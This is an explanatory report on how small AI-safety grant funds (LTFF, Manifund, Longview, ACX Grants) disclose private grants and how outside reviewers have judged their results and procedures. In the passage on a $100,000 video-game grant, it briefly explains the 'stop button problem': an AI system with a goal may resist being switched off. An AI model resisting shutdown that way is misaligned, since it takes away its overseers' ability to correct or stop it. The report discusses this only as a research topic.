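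In April 2022 another reader, Jay Quigley, asked how the fund could convince donors that their money was not disappearing into "mysterious black holes". Parikh, who had just taken over EA Funds, replied that it referred private grants to private funders so that donors did not pay for work they could hardly see. Parikh added that EA Funds was mostly meant for people who were happy to rely on the managers' judgement.

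Robert Jones pointed out a problem with the second answer, which was that Giving What We Can was recommending funds like these to "most people", who are in no position to judge a fund manager. The funds' pages listed reasons not to donate, but did not warn that a fund might leave some of its spending unexplained. After FTX collapsed, an anonymous reader asked whether the managers now understood why people hesitated to give to funds that did not account for all their grants.

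The LTFF's figures also cast doubt on Parikh's first answer. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report their grants publicly, but it referred only two applications to other funders. The LTFF's donors therefore seem to have paid for most of the private grants. Parikh also said that the charity's trustees oversaw large grants. This gave donors some protection, but many private grants were small, and trustees who check whether a grant is lawful may not consider whether it is a good idea.

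### How many grants were private?

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports 25 private grants that the fund published without the recipients' names and another 13 that it left out completely. The table compares these figures with earlier ones, assuming that each report's total includes its private grants.

| Period | All LTFF grants | Private grants | Share of grants | Share of money |
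|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| November 2020 to May 2021 | 27 | 2 without names | 7% | 5% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 52 with no public report | 16% | 12% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | 25 without names and 13 with no public report | 27% | 25% |

The rise may be smaller than it looks, because the 2023 report did not say whether other grantees had withheld only their names. The share of grants with no public report fell from 16% to 9%. Zhang put the share of anonymous grants at about 10% in 2024, which is consistent with the 9% figure.

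Most of the anonymous grants in the 2023 report were for $30,000 or less, but the larger ones accounted for most of the money. Very few of the anonymous grants involved dangerous information, and a fund manager did not want to use those few to justify keeping the others anonymous. Many applicants did not want people to associate them with effective altruism. This seems reasonable for a student who is unsure about a career and wants $10,000, but it is a weaker reason for somebody asking for a $200,000 salary.

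Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants by 2024. They were originally for people with sensitive personal problems or dangerous research, but Zhang suspected that some grantees now asked for anonymity because having a public funder was annoying. Another manager disagreed. Zhang did describe one anonymous grant, a $17,000 top-up for research on the security of new biotechnology, without naming the grantee. Zhang reported that an academic in the field and another biosecurity researcher had supported it, and thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year.

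### Ways to protect both donors and grantees

Fritz suggested publishing totals by category, so the fund might report spending $100,000 on mental health support in one quarter without naming anybody. Bergal liked the idea, but wanted to let grantees opt out of even very broad categories. Totals work best when a category contains many grants, because a lone $8,000 grant might be easy to recognise. Readers also couldn't tell from totals whether a manager had funded a friend.

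Another proposal would let people donate only to public grants. In the discussion of the 2023 report, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said the fund could probably offer this if enough donors cared, despite the administrative cost. Others thought it would make no practical difference. For example, if donors restricted $5 million of a $10 million fund to public grants, the fund would pay for $1 million of private grants from the other $5 million.

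The restriction would start to matter before private grants ran out of money. If donors restricted $8 million, private grants would take half of the remaining $2 million. Donors who had been comfortable with 10% of their money going to private grants might not accept 50%, and might then restrict their gifts too.

The same manager suggested showing private write-ups to larger donors if the grantee agreed. This would help those donors, but small donors would still have to trust the fund.

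A confidential audit could protect all donors. An outsider would read the private applications, check that the money reached the right people and that managers with personal ties had recused themselves, and publish only the conclusions. At one hour per grant and $100 an hour, auditing the 52 private grants from 2022 and early 2023 would have cost $5,200, or about 0.4% of the grants' value. Finding an auditor whom both donors and grantees trust, as the audit would require, might be harder than paying for one.

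### What funders publish in 2026

Small funders still differ widely in what they make public.

| Funder | Recipients and amounts | Reasons | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's regranting programme | Published for each regrant | The regrantor's own explanation | Very little |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Published for each round | A general account of the method, but no reasons for each grant | Evaluations and some evaluators' names |
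| Emerging Challenges Fund | Published in an annual report | A summary of each project, how it should help and the organisation's record | Few details of the grants, but Longview also runs private funds |
| Transformative AI Fund | Promised for public grants | Promised for a selection of grants | Names and details of private grants |

Manifund shows the regrantors' reasons on each project's page. Four regrantors gave Lightcone Infrastructure a total of $135,000. One of them, Lauren Mangla, wrote that she gave $50,000 because she thought Lightcone was great and that it had trouble raising money from the usual funders. She also named her own employer. Readers can see who decided and why, but a couple of friendly sentences are much less informative than Habryka's account of his doubts about Turner. Regrantors also know that the recipient will read what they write.

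The Survival and Flourishing Fund explains its method in detail. Each Recommender estimates how much good each additional amount of money would do for a project, and an algorithm then goes through the Recommenders in turn, distributing money according to their estimates. The fund doesn't publish those estimates. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* reproduces a typical record from 2025, which lists $1,535,000 from Jaan Tallinn and another $500,000 in matching money. The record gives no reason for the grant, which is more than the LTFF spent in all of 2020. Tallinn can ask the Recommenders for their reasons, and the fund has no small donors who might complain.

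Longview treats small and large donors differently. Its Emerging Challenges Fund was open to any donor and supported work that was easy to explain. Longview's 2024 report lists $150,000 for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government, and gives updates on the previous year's grants. The report combines $733,000 for six European organisations in one line of its summary. Longview says 2,171 donors gave the fund $1.5 million in 2025, which paid for six grants. That was about 3% of the more than $50 million Longview directed that year.

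Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds only to donors, which lets those funds support confidential or riskier work. It states publicly that its *Frontier AI Fund* supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and offers the full report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. Its public fund, the *Emerging Challenges Fund*, is closing, and Longview promises a final report on that fund's grants later in 2026.

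The Transformative AI Fund has promised to publish more than the LTFF did in most years. EA Funds will list the fund's public grants in its database and publish quarterly reports with breakdowns by subject and grant size, an assessment of impact and representative write-ups. It will keep a grant private only if it and the grantee decide that publicity would be wrong, and will still count that grant in the totals. Fritz proposed something very similar in 2021.

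EA Funds has asked people to judge the new fund by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. The first report is due by the end of 2026 and does not seem to have appeared yet. The LTFF's managers made a similar promise for the ARM Fund, which they launched in December 2023. ARM Fund's *Grants* says detailed announcements are coming "soon" and for now lists grants that the same team recommended for the LTFF.

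### What Manifund's Trace can show

Trace combines many of these records, so a donor can look up an organisation's funders in one place. It can also reveal grants that a funder has not announced, because Manifund takes data from American charities' tax filings and from recipients as well as from funders.

AI assigns most of Trace's subject labels and may get them wrong, which matters to a donor who wants to know how much money goes to a field such as AI policy. The database also includes many animal welfare grants, because EA Funds and Coefficient Giving publish them alongside their AI grants, but *Announcing Trace* warns that Trace's coverage of animal welfare is incomplete.

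Trace cannot recover a name that both the funder and the grantee keep secret, and it does not show why a funder chose a project or whether the two had personal ties. Past grants also don't show how much money an organisation has left, so a funder would still have to ask. Brooks complained that nobody outside a project could tell whether it already had enough money or would close without another $30,000.

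## What became of the grants that have been followed up?

A grants database shows what a fund paid for but not what came of it. Small funders seldom follow up on more than a fraction of their grants. The LTFF made more than 820 grants, and the fullest public review of their results assessed 23 of them.

### How does a fund learn about results?

By 2024 the LTFF was asking grantees for a progress report every six months. Its managers found the reports useful when the same person applied for another grant, but did not publish them.

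A fund can also pay in stages, releasing each part when the grantee reaches an agreed target. The LTFF had occasionally done this, but thought that agreeing on the targets could easily double the work of evaluating an application. At the earlier estimate of twelve staff hours per grant and $100 an hour, that would add $1,200, or 3% of a $40,000 grant. Staged payments would therefore be worthwhile if they saved more than 3% of the grant money on average.

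Recovering money after a project fails is harder. The LTFF's agreements often let it reclaim a grant if progress was unsatisfactory, but it was reluctant to do so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress in advance. It was much more willing if the grantee had spent the money on something else. Two ACX grantees offered to give money back themselves, one after finding that the research would cost far more than the grant.

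In 2019 Habryka said the LTFF's managers had no time to keep in touch with every grantee. He planned to look closely at an earlier grant when its recipient applied again, because he expected many to reapply and thought he would evaluate the earlier grant better when a new decision depended on it. He also considered hiring someone half-time to follow up with grantees and help with research and write-ups.

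This plan would miss anyone who never reapplied, whether because the project had failed or because a larger funder had taken it over.

### Sempere's review of the LTFF

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Sempere looked into what the LTFF's grantees from November 2018 and April 2019 had done. By then they had had at least two years to produce something. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He contacted few people, partly to save money and partly to see how much an outsider could find out.

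Sempere left out five grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He did not want to evaluate people who had told him things without knowing that he might later judge their work. He sorted the other 23 by how their results compared with what he would have expected.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
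| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), representing 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere could not judge six of the other 12. Without those six, the success rate is 11 out of 17, or 65%. If all six went well, it is 17 out of 23, or 74%. Including the five grants he left out, the rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79% of all 28. Sempere gave a lower figure, 30% to 40%, without showing how he reached it.

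The six unknown grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so they make up a larger share of the money than of the number of grants. Sempere first assumed that grantees with little to show online had achieved little. He changed his mind after following up on some grants, because several grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two of his verdicts, one of them on the $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI safety. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view if the LTFF made such a grant every year. Miles also had income from supporters, so the views could not all be credited to the grant, but Sempere thought even 30 cents a view would be cheap. He rated the grant better than expected,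 but noted that nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers or donors. In 2024 an LTFF manager said they knew of people who credited the videos with their decision to work on AI safety.

The other verdict was on a $50,000 grant to Kocherga, a community centre in Moscow for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. It then moved online and held 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant's outcome as good as expected, but he relied mostly on Matyuhin's account, and the centre's website was in Russian.

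Sempere kept the other verdicts private because he thought they might hurt people, so outsiders can't check 21 of the 23 ratings. A researcher who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a public verdict could lead others to treat them worse. Most of these researchers had taken a reasonable risk that did not work out. His judgements were also speculative, and a mistake would most harm the person he had judged. He showed the full version to some of the LTFF's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful.

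Grantees who had already done the same sort of work did significantly better than those who had not, so checking for similar past work would help a fund choose between applicants. But it would also favour people who could afford to work unpaid until they had work to show.

The review is also old and covers little of the fund's work. Sempere rated about 3% of the LTFF's grants, representing a little over 2% of its money, based on lifetime totals from EA Funds. The rated grants date from when the managers still discussed applications together, and some were for community-building, not AI safety.

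### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the LTFF gave $100,000 to the company Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game that would explain the "stop button problem" to the public and to people in technical fields. The problem is that an AI system with a goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off.

Almost two years later, a critic went through the EA Funds database looking for results and found no mention of the game anywhere else. The company had released one game, a city-building simulator called NewCity, in 2020, but had since abandoned it and published the source code. The critic also doubted that the new game would have been worth $100,000 even if it had come out, since Miles had explained the stop button problem clearly in two videos in 2017.

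Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. He had approved it when money from FTX was plentiful and good projects were hard to find. He said that most early-stage software projects fail, and that $100,000 buys only two to five months of a competent engineer's time at market rates. He added that the developer might still publish something.

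The LTFF had not paid this grant in stages. It did not try to recover the money because it believed the developer had worked the promised hours. One reader thought this was the right test for a project that produces nothing, since a fund cannot promise donors a successful game but can check that the developer made an honest attempt.

The managers also disagreed about whether a finished game would have done much good. *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips, had more than 450,000 players in its first eleven days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into AI safety because of it. Habryka knew several people who first came across safety ideas through the game, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000 to the field.

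The critic claimed to have found many worse grants, including some to video-makers who had made almost nothing and researchers who had published no papers, but did not list them. The critic chose Lone Pine Games because it was a company and not an individual. One grant chosen this way cannot show how often the LTFF's grants failed. The fund asked for the list to compare the critic's findings with its own progress reports.

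The LTFF also said in this discussion that it had commissioned some reviews of its past grants but was unhappy with the results, and that better reviews should be a priority for the second half of 2024. Parikh's 2026 announcement, *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, did not include a review. It is unclear whether Lone Pine Games ever released anything from the project.

### What ACX grantees reported

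Scott Alexander has twice asked his grantees for updates and published their responses. For Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Project Updates* (2022), he asked the first group, after about a year, to rate their progress from 1 to 10, where 5 meant about as well as expected. The average was 6.5. Of the 33 scores he published, 24 were above 5 and five were below.

73% of these grantees thought they were doing better than expected, while Sempere put 26% of the LTFF's grants in that category. Alexander thought the scores might be high because people had been too modest when they applied, because they were exaggerating now, or because things really had gone well. Several of the projects had also received much larger sums from FTX soon after his grants.

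Some early scores were a poor guide to what happened next. A team building software to check the design of drug trials gave itself 10 out of 10 in 2022. It improved its methods a great deal, but switched to AI safety research after GPT-4 came out.

The second review, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025), has 73 entries from the 2021 and 2024 rounds. Seventeen grantees sent no new update, and many people told Alexander that his request had gone to their spam folders. He filled some of the gaps by looking up what the grantees had done.

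Seven of the entries were for AI safety. One grantee needed money to travel to interviews for professorships and now leads AI safety research at a university. Luca De Leo, who wanted to start in the field, wrote in 2022 that he was 90% sure applying was the most pivotal thing he would ever do. He now runs an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires. A third grant paid for a research workshop, which took place and led to a published write-up.

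The Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI, had finished its first class of seven fellows. Apart Research, which helps new researchers into AI safety, was still running but urgently needed money. In June 2025, four of Manifund's regrantors gave it $115,000. De Leo, Tarbell and Apart were among the grantees who had sent Alexander no update, so he relied on public information about them.

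The last two grants went to the Australian group that became Good Ancestors. It gave evidence on AI safety to the Australian Senate alongside Google, Microsoft and Facebook, and was the only non-profit to do so in person. Alexander credits it with getting the government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, among other things. He thinks its work justifies a substantial part of the roughly $3 million spent on both rounds. But he wonders whether lobbyists are just better than scientists at sounding successful. Some other grantmakers had told him that a lobbying group they funded looked excellent but might be doing harm by taking attention away from better ones.

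All seven grants succeeded by a low standard, since the work took place or the grantee stayed in the field. None of the updates could show that AI had become safer as a result. Counting only these seven leaves out people who came to AI safety from other projects, such as the drug-trial team and a political candidate who lost an election and now works at an AI policy think tank.

Alexander tried to estimate the value of the whole programme, most of which had nothing to do with AI. He estimated that start-ups from the two rounds were worth about $50 million. An investor at that stage would usually own about 5%, a stake worth $2.5 million. About a fifth of the grants had gone to would-be start-ups, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they would be "worth" another $10 million. Much of the start-up value came from one company, and Alexander used the figure only as a sanity check.

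His more practical lesson was that people with good credentials usually did better than small, scrappy start-ups, which disappointed him. When he liked an idea but could not see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting first result, his doubt was almost always justified. Both lessons favour safer choices, but they would count against start-ups like Manifold, which was one of his greatest successes.

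Alexander has also tried using judges. For Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, five people, including him, valued each of 18 forecasting projects after six months. Private investors had paid for the projects, hoping to sell the credit for any successes to grantmakers, so those who backed failures lost their money. The judges had to value every project, including those that had collapsed, whereas a survey covers only the grantees willing to answer. However, none of the 18 was an AI safety project, and six months would be too soon to judge most research.

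The 42 grants in *ACX Grants Results 2025* are only about a year old, and Alexander does not seem to have published a follow-up yet.

### Manifund's favourites and its doubts

Manifund has published two reviews of its regrants. Its own staff wrote both and hand-picked the grants they covered. In *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), Richardson discussed three regrants that he liked and three that he thought were a poor fit for the programme. He had recently joined Manifund and described his opinions as low-confidence.

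Richardson's favourite grants were small and early. Timaeus received $143,200 to find out whether a new way of studying how neural networks develop during training was worth pursuing. Richardson thought it was, and Timaeus has since published several papers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, received $37,000. It grew from 26,000 subscribers to 51,000 and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media. The third grant, $9,000, helped pay for a survey of AI safety research. The survey was published but got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the previous year's, and one of the two regrantors who funded it was less sure than Richardson that it had been a good grant.

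The other three grants were larger on average and totalled $550,000, nearly three times as much as Richardson's favourites received. Epoch AI received $200,000 for a new test of advanced models, but the proposal was confidential, and Richardson worried that such tests help companies make AI more capable. A regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, gave $250,000 to a publication run by the Center for AI Safety, which he heads. SaferAI, a French group that rates how companies manage risk, received $100,000, but Richardson thought it might be growing too fast.

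Two of the regrantors disagreed with him. Hendrycks pointed out that the publication had existed for only a couple of weeks. Adam Gleave, who had funded SaferAI, said it was one of very few groups with any influence on AI policy in the European Union, and that it could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Austin Chen added that Manifund was not calling any of the three a bad grant. It was asking whether they needed a regranting programme, since most of the money went to established groups that other donors could support directly.

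In a 2026 appeal for donations, Manifund listed its greatest successes. Staff had asked Claude to rank every regrant, and six of Claude's top eight made the list. Timaeus and ChinaTalk appeared again. The list also included a $7,200 grant that let Rob Long spend five weeks studying whether AI systems could be conscious, instead of applying for jobs. He later founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and tested one of Anthropic's models for signs of welfare.

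The list also includes $190,000 from Hendrycks for questions that test whether models know how to make dangerous weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Researchers now widely use these questions to measure whether they can remove such knowledge from a model. In 2025 Hendrycks had suggested this grant as a fairer example than the publication, because it was similar and older. A grant can therefore fit Richardson's standard poorly and still have some of the programme's best results.

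The seven recipients on the list make up 3% of the 201 projects Manifund has backed. They received about $741,000, or roughly 15% of the $5.1 million it has regranted. Manifund has not published a similar review of the other 194 projects.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as a start-up and its donors as investors. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, and in 2026 it merged into Resolution, which received $160 million. If Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit for that grant, its share is $32 million, 53 times what it raised in 2023. Manifund's $143,000 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the programme has ever spent.

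This depends heavily on the 20% figure, which Manifund chose to be cautious, given that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. The stake would be worth $19 million at 50% and $3.8 million at 10%. The grant would pay for the whole programme only if the figure were at least about 14%.

### Longview's public fund

Longview Philanthropy's own grantmakers report on its Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF), which Longview says has granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes the six grants of 2025 mostly by what the recipients were working on, such as training people for government jobs and arranging talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. It was probably too early to say more. The final report Longview has promised for 2026 could show what the fund's earlier grants achieved.

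### Can these results be compared?

The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Review | Who judged | What it covered | Missing evidence | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere, 2021 | An outsider | 23 LTFF grants | 6 grants | At least as good as expected | 11 of 23 |
| ACX Grants, 2022 | The grantees | 40 projects on all subjects | 7 without a public score | Better than expected | 24 of 33 |
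| ACX Grants, 2025 | Alexander and the grantees | 7 AI safety grants | 3 sent no update | The work happened or the grantee stayed in the field | 7 of 7 |
| Manifund, 2025 | A staff member | 6 chosen regrants | None | Good use of regranting | 3 of 6 |
| Manifund, 2026 | Staff, with Claude's help | The best of 201 projects | No results for 194 | Later growth, funding or influence | 7 successes |

The last column is not a sound basis for ranking the funders. Alexander's perfect score comes from the easiest standard, and Richardson's 50% reflects a decision to discuss three grants of each kind. Sempere's figure is the closest to a success rate, because he started with every grant in two rounds. The two reviews that compared results with expectations differ too much to combine, because one relied on the grantees, who knew more about their work than Sempere did and had more reason to praise it.

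### What would a fuller review cost?

Readers of the Lone Pine Games discussion suggested spending 2% to 8% of a fund's budget on evaluation. For the LTFF, that would have been $700,000 to $2.8 million over its lifetime. One reader proposed a cheaper system in which grantees would report what they had done on a form that automatically showed what they had promised, and somebody would check a random sample of the answers. Alexander's experience suggests that many grantees would not reply without a reminder.

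A fund could also choose 100 past grants at random and pay an outsider to spend five hours reviewing each, including a conversation with the grantee. At $100 an hour, this would cost $50,000, about 0.14% of what the LTFF gave away. If half of the 100 had gone well, the success rate for all the fund's grants would probably be between 40% and 60%. The reviewer could publish the totals and keep the individual verdicts private, as Sempere did. A fund that relies on a few large successes would also need to look closely at its best-known grants, because a random sample could easily miss them.

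## What have outside reviews of the funds themselves found?

Reviewers of a fund assess whether its managers and procedures are likely to use the next donation well, not just what past recipients did with their grants. Grant results alone can mislead, because a careless fund can get lucky with one grant and a careful fund can have a run of failures. A few funders use Elevate Philanthropy's *Philanthropic fund evaluation system* to distinguish funds that bring in new money from those that use up resources without adding much.

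Past grants are an especially poor guide when other funders would have paid for the same projects. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a fund, which passes it to a group that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have supported. Open Philanthropy can now spend $100,000 on something else, so the donation's effect depends on what that is. A reviewer who looked only at the group's work would miss this.

Outsiders have rarely reviewed small funds. When Giving What We Can published its first reviews in November 2023, it said there had been no earlier independent reviews.

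### What Giving What We Can examined

Giving What We Can wanted to know which funds to recommend to donors. Its donors already gave heavily to the LTFF. Six of the 16 fundraising organisations it surveyed wanted a review of Longview, which runs the Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF).

Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* describes how the researchers began with a general list of questions and asked for documents. The list asked whose welfare a fund tries to improve, how it measures success and whether it really looks for the projects that would do the most good. The researchers then chose the questions that would decide the recommendation and showed them to the fund for comment. They spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence, which comes to about $8,000 at $100 an hour.

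The researchers who evaluated the ECF mainly examined the quality of Longview's process, the value of its past grants and how the fund compared with the LTFF. Longview shared some private material on every ECF grant (Townsend, 2023, *Evaluation report*). The researchers read almost the whole internal case for several grants and what Longview had told donors about the rest. They also saw Longview's internal guide to grantmaking, an annotated list of its advisers, and some or all of the reasoning behind six of its past grants or investigations.

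### What the reviewers found

Townsend described two grants in detail without naming the recipients. For one, Longview had consulted two independent experts and an earlier funder, and had made money conditional on how the project's first year went. Townsend found no significant gaps in the argument for the grant, but did not know the technical field and so had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

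Townsend knew the other recipient better. Longview had not fully checked its forecasts about that recipient, so Townsend checked them against public information and found that the recipient had done at least as well as predicted. Townsend thought Longview's notes on the people involved were somewhat unbalanced because they contained nothing negative.

Other files were less detailed, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. The longer files were mostly for larger grants, so some of this variation was probably sensible. Longview checked its forecasts only when it renewed a grant. It also had no defined funding bar, but it persuaded Townsend that it made few enough grants to rank them against each other without one.

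The reviewers wanted the LTFF to reply faster and to produce more written reasoning, with better quality and more variety. They blamed the shortcomings in both areas mainly on the fund's difficulty in adding managers as applications grew. Thin records also make a fund harder to review, because a reader cannot tell whether a manager who wrote little thought carefully about the grant.

| | LTFF | Emerging Challenges Fund |
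|---|---|---|
| Typical grants | Many small ones, often to individuals and new projects | Fewer, larger ones, usually to organisations |
| Main strengths | Good applicants, a sound basic selection process and room for more money | Expert advisers, careful procedures and grants that donors can understand |
| Main weaknesses | Thin written reasoning and slow replies | Uneven investigations and one-sided public reports |
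| Likely effect of a donation | More likely to pay for work that nobody else would fund | More likely to free another funder's money |

The ECF's reports were one-sided because they left out the arguments against each grant, although Longview had usually considered these internally. Giving What We Can was largely responsible, because it had written the reports.

Townsend thought the LTFF's procedures needed more improvement than the ECF's, but did not conclude that the ECF's grants did more good. Giving What We Can recommended both funds and split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

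### What does "no clearly better alternative" mean?

Giving What We Can recommended each fund partly because it knew of no clearly better way for donors to reduce catastrophic risks. It had reviewed only these two funds in that field and had not yet looked at a similar fund run by Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving. It regarded Manifund as a platform, not an expert evaluator.

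Giving What We Can had first planned a higher standard that required funds to reliably choose the most cost-effective projects. Outside readers objected that no fund could claim to meet this standard, taken literally. In a public question-and-answer session, Giving What We Can explained that a fund could count as the best option even if the quality of its work hadn't particularly impressed the researchers, for example if it was the only fund in its field.

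The recommendations are therefore evidence that two people read some of the funds' internal documents, found no disqualifying fault and expected the funds to use more money well. They are not evidence that most of the grants succeeded or that either fund was better than funds nobody had reviewed.

One donor had assumed, partly from how Giving What We Can presented its recommendations, that the LTFF was at least comparable to GiveWell. Townsend, who had since left Giving What We Can, replied that someone who took AI risk very seriously might still prefer the LTFF, even if its evaluations were weaker than GiveWell's. In another discussion, a defender of the LTFF accepted that its analysis was not comparable to GiveWell's. GiveWell's average grant was over $5 million, about 125 times the LTFF's, so it could put far more work into each one.

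Giving What We Can divided the money equally because it could not justify preferring one fund, so the equal split did not mean that the funds were equally good.

### How independent were the reviewers?

Giving What We Can had started the ECF in 2022 and asked Longview to run it. Partway through the review, Giving What We Can stopped managing the fund's communications, saying this would help it reach a more impartial decision. But it was still judging a fund it had helped to design. Townsend counted the ECF's close similarity in goals to Giving What We Can's own new fund as a point in its favour. Giving What We Can, Longview and EA Funds were also all part of Effective Ventures at the time.

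Longview removed sensitive details from some files, including its calculation of how much to give when several funders wanted to support the same group. This was a serious gap because the case for the ECF depended partly on how well Longview worked with other funders. Townsend saw plenty of indirect evidence of cooperation but did not check any detailed examples.

The two researchers had some experience of grantmaking in this field but no deep knowledge of the subjects. They asked outsiders for comments only once they had a draft, and later wished they had asked earlier. Two of the three outsiders worked at Founders Pledge, which runs a competing fund. Townsend also warned that experts often disagree about whether a grant is good or harmful, and that there are few results to show who is right.

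### What did later reviews conclude?

Giving What We Can never reviewed either fund again. In 2024 it looked at other fields and kept recommending both funds. It wrote in *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* that it expects grantmakers to change more slowly than individual charities. That year it stopped recommending an animal charity's campaign, partly because it was unwilling to rely on the previous year's information.

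But a verdict on a grantmaker can change quickly. In the 2024 round, Giving What We Can recommended an animal welfare grant programme it had passed over a year earlier, because the programme had improved. It declined to recommend Founders Pledge's global health fund, partly because the senior researcher who managed it had left.

Giving What We Can's 2025 round covered GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed new reviews of the LTFF and the ECF among the next priorities, but both funds announced they were closing before the reviews took place.

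The 2023 reviews therefore guided funding for nearly three years. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* had paid each of the two funds about $1.1 million by July 2026, according to its list of payments, with pounds and euros converted to dollars. Donors also gave to both funds directly.

In 2026, Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for review in this field, but only one, Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, was ready. Giving What We Can hoped to have results by December. It plans more reviews in early 2027, and EA Funds has agreed to a review of the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can will probably hold some donations until then.

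For now, Giving What We Can lists the Transformative AI Fund without recommending it. It considers it a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund about $1 million that they could have distributed themselves, though Parikh planned to advise the new fund.

### The dispute over EA Funds' management

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) was much more critical of EA Funds in its *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*. The report covers "meta" work, which helps the effective altruism movement do more good, for example by recruiting people or comparing causes. Meta Charity Funders, a group of donors to such work, commissioned the report.

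CEARCH interviewed experts and surveyed the wider community, and found general agreement that EA Funds' leaders had not performed very well and that the EA Infrastructure Fund was not running smoothly. CEARCH thought the criticism had merit and that some improvements, such as hiring more staff, would be fairly straightforward.

Much of this criticism concerns the Infrastructure Fund, which supports community-building, rather than the LTFF. Parikh headed both funds, and both had the same published target for replies, so the complaints about leadership and speed are relevant to both. But CEARCH did not assess how well the LTFF's managers judged safety research.

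Zhang, who was then helping with EA Funds' public communications, agreed that its replies were slower than it wanted and that its funds had sometimes been short of staff, but thought it unfair to single out EA Funds. Zhang quoted an experienced fundraiser's impression that it was faster on average than Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. CEARCH replied that EA Funds should be judged by its own target of answering every application within two months and most within three weeks, because applicants plan around it.

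Zhang argued that bad funding decisions are costly and that most effective altruist funders have struggled to find good grantmakers. The LTFF's trouble recruiting technical experts supports the second claim. Zhang conceded that EA Funds could do significantly more to hire people.

The sharpest disagreement was about CEARCH's evidence. CEARCH had described the views of "EA Funds leadership" using notes from one informal call with the organisation's project lead. According to Zhang, the project lead disputed almost all of these descriptions and had not expected a public report. CEARCH had not shown EA Funds a draft. CEARCH stood by its notes and replied that nobody had asked it to keep the call private.

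The notes could be accurate but still misleading. For example, they record scepticism about research that compares causes, yet the Infrastructure Fund had made very large grants for such research, and a fund's spending is better evidence of its policy than a casual remark on a call.

After the dispute began, CEARCH asked some of its other interviewees to check its account. One confirmed that it was broadly correct but softened the claim that a major donor had stopped coordinating grants with others because of frustration with EA Funds. The interviewee said this was "likely" one reason. CEARCH could have made such corrections before publication.

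CEARCH pointed out that it might need money from the Infrastructure Fund, so it had a reason not to criticise the fund. When discussing whether funders favoured certain countries, it warned that people who had failed to get money might be more likely to answer its survey. If so, the survey would also make opinions of EA Funds look worse than they were.

### Can a donor rely on these reviews?

A donor with little time can reasonably use Giving What We Can's reviews to check for obvious problems. The reviews are too limited to help a donor choose between the two funds, and by 2026 they were too old to show much about how either fund worked. CEARCH's report gives donors good reason to ask EA Funds about staffing and delays, but it is a poor basis for judging the LTFF's grants.

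A stronger review would need a random sample of applications, including rejected ones. Townsend saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, so the review had little evidence about what Longview turned down. Outside experts could score the sample without knowing the fund's decisions. If they rated the rejected projects as highly as the funded ones, the fund's judgement would be adding little.

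The reviewers would also need complete files under a confidentiality agreement, records of conflicts of interest, the dates of each application and reply, and permission to contact applicants. The fund should see a draft to correct factual errors, but should not control the conclusions.

If two experts each spent two hours on each of 40 applications, the work would take 160 hours and cost $16,000 at $100 an hour. Adding $8,000 for a review like Giving What We Can's would bring the total to $24,000, about 2% of what its Risks and Resilience Fund gave each fund. If one of the two funds did twice as much good per dollar as the other, and a better review had identified it, giving it all the money could have done a third more good.

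## Why is it hard to tell whether a safety grant worked?

Even a reviewer with complete files and plenty of time would struggle to work out how much safer a grant made the world. Safety funders want to prevent disasters, and when no disaster happens, they cannot easily tell whether the grant prevented one.

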